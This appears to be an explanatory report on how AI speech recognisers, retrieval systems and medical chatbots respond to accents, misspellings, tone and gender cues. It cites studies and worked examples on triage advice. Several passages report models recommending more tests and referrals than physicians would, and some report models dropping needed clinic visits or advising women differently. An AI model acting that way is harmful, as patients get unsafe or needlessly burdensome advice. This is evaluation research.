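In the NatWest recordings, most recognisers had fairly similar error rates across four accent groups, with gaps of 1.5 to 3.3 points. The exception was Qwen3-ASR when it processed speech in one-second pieces for speed, as a live assistant might. Its word error rate was then 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for the other groups. When the same model processed whole recordings, the Scottish rate fell to 11.4%, in line with the other groups, so the one-second setting had caused most of the disadvantage.

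In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested commercial voice agents on customer-service calls with simulated callers. Accents reduced performance more than background noise or interruptions did, but the effect depended heavily on the company. With accented callers, xAI's agent lost 38% of the performance it had achieved on clear American speech, while Google's lost almost none. The agents date from late 2025 and early 2026, so the ranking may have changed, but Google's result shows that a product can handle a range of accents without a large loss.

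People with dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy, face a larger problem. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested 25 systems on more than 11,000 recordings. The best got 13.4% of words wrong, and error rates rose sharply with the severity of the impairment. Telling the models the speaker's diagnosis didn't help and often made the transcripts worse. Fine-tuning one model on impaired speech cut its error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers it had not been trained on, which suggests that much of the problem comes from having too little impaired speech in the training data.

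## How a misspelled question fetches the wrong documents

A strong language model can usually understand a question despite a typo, but the search software that fetches documents for it is often simpler and handles typos less well. That software may search the whole web, a shop's catalogue or a few thousand medicine leaflets.

### How retrieval works

The oldest method is keyword matching. Before any questions arrive, software builds an index that lists the documents containing each word. The search engine then looks up each word of a question and gives points to the documents that contain it. Rare words add more points because they narrow down the topic. In the simplest version, a word adds log(N ÷ n) points, where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. BM25, a standard formula, also accounts for how often the word appears in a document and how long the document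 is.

Suppose a health service has 10,000 leaflets, of which 100 mention lisinopril and 400 mention ibuprofen. With base-10 logarithms, "lisinopril" is worth 2 points and "ibuprofen" 1.4, so a leaflet about taking the two together scores 3.4 and ranks near the top. The misspelling "ibuprofin" appears in no leaflet and adds no points, so the right leaflet scores only 2, the same as every other leaflet that mentions lisinopril. If the message is "can i take ibuprofin w lisinopril, bp been high", the word "high" may then push general pages about high blood pressure above the right leaflet.

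Newer systems match by meaning. A model converts each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and later does the same with the question. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. The search engine compares the question's embedding, q, with each document's, d, using cosine similarity, q·d ÷ (|q| |d|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The letters don't have to match, so "bp" can land close to "blood pressure" and "ibuprofin" may land close to "ibuprofen". But the embedding model receives the misspelled name as different tokens from the correct spelling. If the question's embedding captures only lisinopril and some unknown medicine, the closest documents will be general pages about lisinopril.

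The search engine then ranks the documents and keeps the first few, often three to five, so a small drop in a document's score can exclude it. For example, the leaflet on the combination might have a similarity of 0.81 and come second when the question is spelled correctly, but fall to 0.74 and sixth place with the typo. A product that keeps five documents would then drop it. Some products re-rank the candidates with a slower, more accurate model, but that model can't recover a leaflet that the first search left out.

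Finally, the product gives the language model the question and the chosen passages, usually with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them.

### What one misspelled word costs the search

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, measured how much misspelling one keyword in each query harms retrieval in eight systems that match by meaning. Their score is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The figures below are for MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries that average six words.

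| Retrieval model | Relative loss from one misspelled word |
|---|---|
| Contriever, an older model | about 42% |
| DIVER and ReasonEmbed, trained for queries that need reasoning | about 27% |
| BGE-M3 | about 17% |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE, general-purpose models built on recent language models | 6–12% |

*Lost in Decoding?* (2026) found a similar divide on the same collection, though its recent models did less well. Misspellings reduced their retrieval performance by about 18 to 26%, compared with 41 to 48% for three other systems. A developer can therefore avoid much of this drop by choosing a different retrieval model. Li and colleagues didn't include keyword matching in this test, so their results don't show how much worse it would have done.

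Synonyms remain a problem even for the best models. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered every model's performance on MS MARCO by 22 to 27%, a larger drop than typos caused in the general-purpose models. Some of the replacements were clumsy, such as "arriving out" for "come out", so natural wording would probably cause a smaller drop. Still, patients often use everyday names for medicines, such as "water pill" for a diuretic, and a spelling corrector won't change those.

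Poor searches lead to wrong answers. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested a system that decides when to search, using the Contriever retriever and a small Llama model. Spelling errors lowered its accuracy from 37.6% to 23.0% on questions that combine several facts, and from 27.6% to 17.6% on simpler ones.

### Why the error compounds

Suppose the model recognises "ibuprofin" but receives only five general pages about treating high blood pressure. It may write that lisinopril lowers blood pressure, that the full effect can take weeks and that the person should keep taking it. Every sentence is true and links to a respectable health site, but the answer omits the warning about ibuprofen.

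A strong model might add the warning from what it learned in training. However, many developers tell the model to use only the retrieved documents, because this reduces invented facts. The same instruction stops the model from filling in what a bad search missed. The best it can then do is reply that the documents don't answer the question.

The links also make the answer look checked. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a safety review of Google's AI search features for children, points out that a citation in an AI search answer means only that the system consulted the document, whereas a researcher's citation means the document supports the statement. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that the cited sources didn't support one in nine claims. Search Engine Land describes the company Oumi's test of 4,326 searches, in which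 Google's summaries were 91% accurate in February, but the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers.

Audits like these would not catch the bad answer about lisinopril, because the cited pages support every sentence in it. To catch the error, an auditor would have to compare the pages with the question the person meant to ask.

### QE-RAG: errors in 20% and 40% of questions

Engineers call answering from retrieved documents "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG. *QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests how well RAG copes with errors in the question. It uses 1,000 questions from each of six existing sets, four with direct questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and WebQuestions) and two with questions that combine facts from several documents (HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA). A search of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia supplies three passages to one of two small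 models, Llama3-8B or Qwen2-7B.

A program added errors to 20% or 40% of the questions. It replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys, replaced letters with similar-looking ones (as when software misreads handwriting), or inserted common misspellings. It changed about 30% of the words in each affected question and, for letter errors, about 30% of the letters in each of those words. "Ibuprofen" would get two or three wrong letters, which is much worse than an ordinary typo.

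The researchers scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows averages over all six sets and both models.

| Method | All questions clean | 20% noisy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 41.8 | 38.0 | 3.8 |
| Model considers whether the question has errors | 41.8 | 37.9 | 3.8 |
| Model summarises the evidence for several possible answers | 42.1 | 37.8 | 4.3 |
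| Second search using the model's first answer | 38.0 | 34.8 | 3.2 |
| Model corrects the question without looking anything up | 27.9 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Model invents an answer page and searches with it | 12.8 | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| Repair 1: retriever trained on noisy questions | 42.3 | 39.1 | 3.2 |
| Repair 2: the same retriever, plus correction guided by retrieved text | 42.3 | 40.2 | 2.2 |

When 40% of questions contained errors, plain retrieval scored 34.4 and the second repair scored 37.5. The published scores for most other methods at that error rate are hard to use because the Qwen2 columns seem to be shifted by one row.

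The 3.8-point loss is an average over all the questions, four-fifths of which hadn't changed. If the unchanged questions scored the same as before, the misspelled ones must have lost about 19 points on average, falling from 42 to about 23, a loss of almost half their score. The 40% test gives nearly the same figure.

The two methods with the smallest losses also perform the worst. Having a model correct questions from its own knowledge scored 14 points below plain retrieval, even on questions with no errors. Zhang and colleagues blame over-correction, in which the model replaces unusual but correct words with common ones. Searching with an invented answer page scored even lower. *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, reports that this technique found more of the relevant documents but often introduced invented context. The assistant's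 developers instead used a small model to fix spelling and fill in references to earlier messages before the search.

Zhang and colleagues also separated a misspelling's effect on retrieval from its effect on how the model reads the question. They gave the models the misspelled question with documents retrieved using the clean one, then the clean question with documents retrieved using the misspelled one. Both combinations produced better answers than using the misspelled question for both steps, and using the clean question for both worked best. Even a model that read typos perfectly would therefore still be hampered by the worse documents that a misspelled question retrieves.

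#### Training the retriever on noisy questions

The first repair trains the embedding model to place a misspelled question near the document that answers the clean version. Each training example has a noisy question q′, the right document d⁺ and a number of wrong documents d⁻. The training program adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −log [ exp(sim(q′, d⁺)/τ) ÷ ( exp(sim(q′, d⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(q′, dⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

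Here sim is the cosine similarity, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over the wrong documents. The temperature, τ, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction in square brackets is the right document's share of the total, so the loss is close to zero when the right document is much more similar to the question than the wrong ones.

For example, suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one wrong document. If the misspelled question has a similarity of 0.6 to the leaflet on the combination and 0.7 to a general lisinopril page, the leaflet's share is 27% and the loss is 1.31. If training raises the leaflet's similarity to 0.8 and lowers the general page's to 0.6, the share rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. The training data also pairs clean questions with the same documents, so the clean and misspelled versions end up close together.

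#### Correcting the question with retrieved text

The second repair is to search with the noisy question first, then give the results to a language model that rewrites the question. If one of those results contains the word "ibuprofen", the model can use that spelling in its rewrite. The product then searches again with the corrected question and answers from the new results.

Without fine-tuning, the model tends to answer the question at this point instead of correcting it. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, each with a question, its retrieved documents and the correct wording. *RACQC*, a system for Chinese search queries, also uses retrieved text to handle rare names and limit over-correction.

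By the same calculation, the trained retriever cut the loss on a noisy question from about 19 points to 16, and adding the correction step cut it to 11 or 12. Neither change lowered the average score on clean questions. However, the same program generated the errors for training and testing, so the gains may be smaller on real misspellings. The correction also depends on the first search. If a misspelled "hydroxyzine" brings up only pages about hydralazine, the retrieved text could lead the model to the wrong drug.

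### A chatbot for health workers in India

Kumar, Reddy and Reddy of the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence in New Delhi tested a chatbot for India's community health workers, who advise families on pregnancy and child health. In *Evaluating Robustness in LLM-based Medical Chatbots*, they started with 509 questions based on government training manuals and made more than 48,000 altered copies. The chatbot searched for pages by meaning, kept five, and replied that it had no answer if those pages didn't contain one. The researchers tried it with five small language models.

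| Change to the question | Drop in how often the right page came up | Extra "no answer" replies |
|---|---|---|
| Letters added | 4 points | 13–18% |
| Letters removed | 7 points | 11–17% |
| Neighbouring keys | 6 points | 14–21% |
| Letters swapped | 4 points | 12–17% |
| Words split in two | 5 points | 6–11% |
| Words respelled by sound | 8 points | 22–27% |
| One medical term misspelled | 6 points | 7–9% |
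| Question reworded | 5 points | 1–8% |

The paper doesn't specify whether the last column is in percentage points or relative to the original count. The noise affected anywhere from under a tenth of the words to all of them, so the averages overstate the effect a typical user would see. The test with one misspelled medical term is the closest to "ibuprofin", and even then the search failed to find the right page noticeably more often.

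Spelling words by sound, as in "risc fakturz for dizeez of the ear", harmed retrieval the most. People make this error when they have heard a word but never seen it written, which is common with medical terms.

When the chatbot did answer, noise made little difference to quality. GPT-4o-mini's answers scored 0.73 out of 1 against the reference answers for both clean and noisy questions, and the other models' scores fell by 0.02 or 0.03 with noise. So in this product, a failed search led to a refusal more often than to a wrong answer. A refusal is safer, but the health worker still doesn't get information that is in the manual. These scores slightly understate the effect of noise, because they leave out the questions the chatbot refused, which were probably the harder ones.

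The researchers also asked 533 questions on subjects such as sport and banking. GPT-4o-mini declined all but one, while the two weakest models answered more than a quarter. But it is easier to recognise that a question about banking is out of scope than to notice that five pages about the right medicine don't cover the combination the person asked about.

Health workers in two districts of Uttar Pradesh recorded 1,026 questions in Hindi. Transcribing the recordings raised the number of "no answer" replies by 4 to 8%. Transcription errors were often in the medical words, which matter most to the search. "Colostrum", the first milk after birth, became "chlorostem", and "asphyxia", a lack of oxygen, became "X physia".

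### AI search summaries and shopping assistants

Surprisingly, no study published in 2026 seems to have tested an AI search summary or a shopping assistant on the same questions with and without misspellings. Common Sense Media cites an estimate of 14 billion Google searches a day. If one in ten still contains a misspelling, that is 1.4 billion a day.

The closest evidence comes from *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which compared ordinary Google results, AI Overviews (the summaries above the results) and the Gemini chatbot on 14,212 queries. The AI systems were more sensitive than ordinary search to small edits in the query, and less stable when the query stayed the same. Common Sense Media found that Google's AI features gave materially different answers to 43% of history questions that were repeated word for word. To show that typos have an effect, a test would therefore have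 to find more change than repeating the same question produces.

Other reports are only anecdotes. *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) shows a summary suggesting that a string of nonsense "might have been a typo" and inviting the user to try again. A writer for Tom's Guide found that the summaries often interpreted mistyped searches correctly. A Common Sense Media tester, however, misspelled "nauseous" in a search describing drug withdrawal and got no AI Overview. The tester didn't repeat the search with the correct spelling, so the misspelling may not have been the cause.

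For shopping assistants, the best evidence is *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), an older audit of Amazon's Rufus. The researchers typed 720 questions into the app in six varieties of English, with and without typos. In one case, a typo turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", and Rufus replied that these "are known for their vintage aesthetic". Typos did more harm when the question was in a less favoured variety, such as Singaporean English.

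The largest failure came from a missing verb, not a misspelling. Rufus got 6% of the answers wrong when a question about a product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" When the question left out "is", as African American and Singaporean English often do, Rufus searched for other products 69% of the time instead of answering, even though the answer was on the product page the shopper had open.

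## How wording, tone and spelling change health advice

A person can get worse health advice even when the search finds the right documents and the model recognises every word. The model may recommend something different because the message sounds anxious or is typed all in lower case. Researchers have studied this mainly through triage, deciding how urgently a person needs care and what kind.

### Nine changes to patient messages

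In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT used 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 artificial cancer cases, each with a medical summary and a message from the patient. They left out sex-specific conditions, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

The researchers then changed each message in nine ways. They used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to add uncertain or colourful language. They used simple rules to add typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or to put the text into all lower case or all capitals.

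In one case, a woman taking two immunotherapy drugs for melanoma asks about a new rash. The colourful version opens with "Oh god", and the uncertain one adds "I think", "perhaps" and "maybe". The typo version misspells four of the 30 words, such as "somekthing" for "something". A careful reader would understand the same question each time. The answer matters because a rash can be a sign that these drugs are making the immune system attack the body.

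GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med replied to each message in the role of a doctor. Llama-3-8B then labeled each reply by whether it advised the patient to self-manage at home, to visit a clinician, or to have a test, referral or other medical resource. The researchers checked these labels by hand. They had doctors' answers for comparison in 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions.

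The table shows the effect of each change in percentage points, after subtracting the variation between repeat runs on the clean message.

| Change to the message | Self-management advice changed | Wrongly switched to self-management | Needed clinic visit wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
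| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

The paper summarises the first column as an average shift of about 7 to 9 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes this as a rise in advice to self-manage, but the column counts shifts in both directions. Shifts towards self-management rose by about 4.6 points on the paper's average, or 3.8 if each of the nine changes counts equally.

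Typos increased changes in self-management advice by 7 points, but changes towards less care rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance, so most of the changes after typos seem to have been towards more care. Using all lower case increased changes towards less care by 5.2 points, almost as much as it increased changes overall.

Average accuracy fell only slightly, so looking at it alone would have missed the patients who wrongly lost a clinic visit. Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that advice changes, not that any one edit reliably shifts it in a particular direction.

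### How far the repeat runs support these figures

The researchers left random sampling on and ran every message three times to measure how much the answers varied by chance, then subtracted that variation from their results. This control, which most studies of input noise lack, makes the averages fairly convincing.

A second check, with random sampling off, is much harder to interpret because the paper's text and table conflict. The text reports that the edits changed 24% of recommendations, on the assumption that answers to unedited messages would never change between runs. But the table lists 24% as the rate for the unedited messages. For self-management, it lists 24.8% for typos, 25.5% for colourful language and 32.5% for swapped gender.

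Typos added less than one point if the table is right. If the text is right, the 24% includes some changes that would have happened anyway, since identical runs can differ even without random sampling. The ranking also differs, with colourful language now well below swapped gender. This check therefore can't confirm the main results.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis, using 1,333 cases drawn from medical exam questions and dermatology. One copy of GPT-4 played the doctor and another the patient. The seven changes they tried here (all but the two changes of tone) lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points. The average loss was 7.6 points in conversations with several questions and 7.5 when the model read the written case, so the figures don't support their claim that conversation makes the problem worse.

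### Comparing models with medical students

A change in a model's advice is less worrying if people change their advice in the same way. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, therefore gave the same texts to four models and 36 medical students. The 800 texts included 100 patient messages, each in a clean version and four altered ones: gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain language and colourful language. Three students answered the same three triage questions about each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

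The students recommended self-management about 37 percentage points more often than the models did. The models almost never recommended it, and almost always recommended a test or other resource.

The paper also concludes that gender and tone affected the models more than the students. It bases this on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the clean text tells you about the answer to the altered one:

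MI = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here, a is the answer to the clean text, b is the answer to the altered text, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. A higher value is supposed to mean more stable advice, but the value can't be high when nearly all the answers are the same, because there is then little to predict.

For example, a model that recommends self-management to 2 patients in 100, and gives the same answers when the wording changes, has a mutual information of 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it to 40 in 100, and changes 10 of the 100 answers when the wording changes, scores 0.51 bits. The student looks more stable on this measure despite being less stable. Since the models' answers were so one-sided, their low scores are weak evidence that tone affected them more than it affected the students.

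*The MedPerturb Dataset* also tested the effect of summarising, which matters for products that shorten or rewrite messages. The researchers turned another 100 cases into simulated conversations and had GPT-4 summarise the patient's side. Students who read the summaries recommended self-management over 30% more often than students who read the original cases, and tests and other resources about 20% less, possibly because the summaries left out or played down symptoms. The models' average recommendations hardly changed.

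### Comparing models with physicians

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, replaced the students with ten physicians averaging 12 years' experience. The test has 6,232 scenarios based on 1,954 cases, with 7,356 physician annotations and about 226,000 model responses. Three physicians read each of 2,454 scenarios, and again no physician saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of the three who read the clean version.

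GPT-4o made the changes. It swapped or removed gender in all types of case, but changed the tone of only Reddit posts and cancer patients' messages. Its instructions were milder than the earlier ones and allowed it to add at most one or two words of emphasis or doubt per sentence. The study didn't test typos.

The table shows results for five models. The last two columns are averages across the three triage questions, using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the change.

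| Model | Clean score, all cases | Points lost, colourful tone | Colourful tone, physicians unchanged | Uncertain tone, physicians unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 10.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 15.9 | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | about 5 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | about 13 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | under 4 | 0.3 | gained 1.3 |

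GPT-4o scored 90.5% on clean cases, slightly higher than individual physicians, even though the comparison favours the physicians because their own votes helped decide the correct answers. Its score fell by 10.1 points when the tone was colourful. Excluding cases where the physicians' majority vote also changed removes about half of that loss.

Across all four changes, including the two to gender, DeepSeek lost 14.2 points and Qwen 13.0 on cases where most physicians still gave the original answer. The physicians gained 0.8 points on the same cases, but this is partly because the researchers kept only cases that met this condition, so the gain is less informative than the models' losses.

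DeepSeek's scores may have fallen because the researchers ran or processed the clean and altered texts differently, rather than because the wording changed. On the clinic-visit question, its score fell by 23 points when they swapped the patient's gender, 21 when they made the tone colourful and 22 when they made it uncertain. These drops are large and similar even though the edits are very different. Its scores on all the altered texts were also lower than it would have got by always giving the most common answer. Comparing repeat runs of the clean texts, as the 2025 study did, would have helped to check this explanation.

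GPT-4o's smaller loss is more believable, though tone may not explain all of it either. On the cancer messages, removing the patient's gender lowered its score by 12.6 points, more than colourful tone did (10.3). This suggests that GPT-4o was sensitive to rewriting in general, but the comparison rests on only 58 cases with physician answers.

### Too little care or too much?

*The Medium is the Message* found that altered messages led models to recommend less care. *Sense and Sensitivity* found that models recommend unnecessary care more often than physicians do, and that altered messages often make this worse. Both findings can be true because the studies compare the models against different baselines.

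Suppose physicians would send 60 of 100 patients to a clinic. A model sends 80 when the patients' messages are clean and 76 when they use colourful language. It still sends too many people, but if two of the four patients it no longer sends needed the visit, the change in wording has made the model more dangerous for them. The 2025 paper would count those two patients, while a comparison of total referrals would show only that the model is too cautious.

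This doesn't fully explain the difference, since the 2026 study often found more unnecessary care after a change. The two studies have no models in common, and the newer models may be more cautious, but that is unlikely to be the main reason. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, close relatives of the 2025 models also almost never recommended self-management for messages from the same two sources.

A more likely explanation is how the researchers asked the question. In *The Medium is the Message*, the models wrote a full reply and another model extracted the recommendations from it. In the other two studies, the models had to answer yes or no. A doctor's written reply might suggest rest and fluids, then tell the patient to come in if the pain gets worse. Llama-3-8B could label that as self-management, whereas a model forced to choose might recommend a visit because it is the safer answer. Nobody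 seems to have tested this directly, for instance by asking one model about the same messages in both ways.

The studies also use different reference answers. The 2025 study used doctors' existing answers for part of its data. The medical students in *The MedPerturb Dataset* agreed with one another only moderately, and most were in their fourth year or earlier. The physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity* agreed much more closely but, like the students, disagreed most about self-management. The same model might seem far too cautious compared with students but only slightly too cautious compared with experienced doctors.

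Differences between the studies' data matter more for the overall rate of unnecessary care than for the effect of tone. All three studies changed the tone only of Reddit questions and cancer messages, but the 2026 study also included exam cases and hospital patients, most of whom plainly needed treatment.

"Self-manage" is also an ambiguous measure of danger. The physicians' instructions allowed them to recommend self-management and a clinic visit together, such as painkillers now and an appointment with the cancer team, so a switch to self-management doesn't always mean that the patient stays away from the doctor. The dropped clinic visits in the 2025 study are a clearer sign of under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case requires. Colourful language led models to wrongly omit a clinic visit for 3.6 more patients in 100. Typos did so for 1.1 more, an increase too small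 to distinguish from chance.

#### What each error does to the patient

One cancer patient in *Sense and Sensitivity* had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. The uncertain version of the patient's message added "some" before "difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. The physicians recommended a visit and a test or other resource for both versions. GPT-4o and three other models made both recommendations for the original message but neither for the uncertain one. A patient who followed the second set of advice could go on eating and drinking too little, and a treatable infection could get worse.

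In another case, a person had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the message was reworded to sound less certain, all five models switched to recommending tests, though the physicians saw no need for them in either version. An unnecessary test costs money, takes up a place that someone else needs, and can turn up a harmless abnormality that leads to further tests.

Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful than recommending an unneeded one. That is true in a single serious case, but unnecessary referrals may be far more common. A product that sends nearly everyone to a doctor also gives little help to someone deciding whether a visit is worth paying for.

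### Differences between patient groups

In *The Medium is the Message*, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for female patients than for male patients after extra spaces were added. With most of the nine changes, the models were also more likely to stop recommending a clinician visit to women than to men, including when the women needed one. Self-management advice varied more for men overall, but the models more often wrongly told women to manage at home.

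The gaps remained when Gourabathina and colleagues removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. Even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time. The researchers take the gaps as evidence that a model's perception of gender affects its advice.

Another explanation is that the male and female patients had different illnesses, and the advice may have been easier to change for one group's cases. The same applies to patients grouped by guessed gender. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it guessed were women. It may have treated women's symptoms less seriously, or it may have tended to guess "male" when a case looked serious.

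In *Sense and Sensitivity*, MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men on the clinic-visit question. When the researchers swapped the genders in the text, MedGemma was still 5.5 points less accurate on the cases that had originally described women. Most of the gap therefore came from the cases, not the stated gender. Most gaps for the other models were too small to distinguish from zero.

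Changing the patient's stated gender within a single case gives better evidence that gender matters. In the 2025 study, this changed self-management advice by 7.8 points more than a repeat run did, and it raised wrong advice to self-manage more than any other change except colourful language. So stated gender can affect the advice even where it should be irrelevant, but these averages don't show whether women or men get worse advice.

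The evidence about other groups is less direct. The researchers used typos and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little experience of technology, and uncertain language to represent people with health anxiety, but none of these people wrote the altered messages. Someone with limited English is more likely to choose the wrong word or leave out a detail than to put random letters in the middle of words, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller than the study found.

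### Spelling mistakes and missing words

Neither of the later MIT studies tested spelling. Joshi's *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (*JMIR AI*, 2026) did, and its results are more reassuring. The study added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike ("heel" for "heal"), or removed words, testing each kind of noise at three strengths, starting at 10%.

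The models were BlueBERT, an older and smaller model that sorts medical text into categories, and versions of GPT and Llama. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results (55.9%), and fell by more than half in 15.

Those 270 results are not 270 separate tests, because Joshi scored each test by several measures and counted every score. Using one score for each test leaves 72:

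| Kind of noise | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5–50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Missing words did the most harm and were the only problem that caused a loss of more than half. This fits the results on typing and dictation, where models could often work out a garbled word but couldn't recover a missing fact.

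Some of the improvements are less impressive than they look. In one case, the model had to classify a research summary about gallbladder cancer. The official label was "digestive system disease", but the model chose "neoplasm" (a tumour), which is also a reasonable answer. When noise garbled words such as "cancer", the model switched to the official label, so its score rose because the most important word was unreadable.

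The models judged the emotion in tweets, classified research summaries and answered questions about medical notes, but none of these tasks involved giving advice. A model can correctly identify the topic of a garbled message and still recommend the wrong level of care. The study therefore supports the view that moderate misspelling usually leaves the meaning intact, but it can't show that models can triage such messages safely.

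### Is tone medical information?

Doctors pay attention to how patients describe their symptoms. "Some difficulty swallowing" sounds milder than "difficulty swallowing", and a patient who calls a headache "really terrible" may have a more serious one. If tone carries such information, a model that changes its advice in response to it may be doing what a good doctor would do.

This objection is strongest against *The MedPerturb Dataset*, where the rewriting model often added more than tone. The uncertain versions of the Reddit questions averaged 264 words, and the originals 164. In one cancer message, a patient says she feels lightheaded and that her husband caught her when she almost passed out. In the uncertain version, she adds that it could be nothing and that the cause might be low blood pressure. In the colourful version, she asks whether she should go to the emergency room. A doctor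 could reasonably answer these three messages differently.

The milder rewrites in *Sense and Sensitivity* reduce this problem. Physicians' accuracy on the patient messages fell by about 5 points when the tone became colourful, but gender changes also lowered it by 4 to 5 points on the same messages. Different physicians read each version, so much of both drops probably reflects ordinary disagreement between doctors. Their reaction to tone itself was too small to detect with confidence.

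GPT-4o lost more than the physicians did, even on cases where their majority view didn't change, which makes it hard to defend all of its changes as good medical judgement. But Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two messages can get the same yes-or-no answer without being medically identical. A doctor might recommend a visit in both cases but want to see one patient much sooner.

The objection barely applies to lower case, extra spaces or a few typos. Suddenly garbled writing can, rarely, be a symptom of a stroke, but many people normally type in lower case. In the 2025 study, lower case still raised wrong advice to self-manage by 4.6 points. This effect was smaller than that of colourful language, but it is stronger evidence of a fault in the models because no doctor would treat a missing capital letter as a sign of better health.

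A product can respond to a person's tone without treating it as evidence that they need less care. If someone writes that their chest pain is "probably nothing", the model can reply in a reassuring tone and still treat the hesitant wording as a reason to ask how long the pain has lasted and whether it spreads to the arm.

### What may have changed in newer models

All the models in these studies are older than those behind today's leading chatbots. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and GPT-4o, the strongest model in the physician comparison, was released in 2024. Newer tests, including those of ChatGPT Health, are better evidence about current products, but they examine different problems.

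The typo figures probably overstate the risk from today's leading models, since recent models lose little accuracy to ordinary misspellings in other tests. The effect of tone on newer models is harder to predict. GPT-4o correctly interpreted "some difficulty swallowing", so better comprehension alone wouldn't fix its advice. A newer model might follow medical guidelines more consistently, or it might detect finer differences in tone and react to them more.

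High accuracy on clean messages doesn't show that a model will handle messy ones well. GPT-4o had the best clean score of the five models, yet colourful tone lowered its accuracy about twice as much as it lowered Llama's. The MIT researchers have published their code, so a developer could run the same kind of test on a current model before using it to give health advice.

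## Missing facts, misleading remarks and safety alerts in consumer products

The patient messages in the MIT triage studies already contained most of the facts a doctor would want. Someone typing to a chatbot at home has to decide which symptoms to mention, so even a correctly spelled message may leave out important ones or include a friend's misleading opinion that the problem is nothing serious.

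### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on what people leave out comes from the trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios from a set of ten, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

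The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no person in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
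|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of people using the models. People using the models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

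### Missing input and unused advice

Given a complete description, one of these models would name a relevant condition for about 95 out of 100 people. In the real conversations it did so for about 69, and only about 34 people then put a relevant condition in their answer. So about 26 fewer people received a relevant suggestion, and about 35 received one but didn't use it. This split is approximate because some participants may have known the answer without the model's help.

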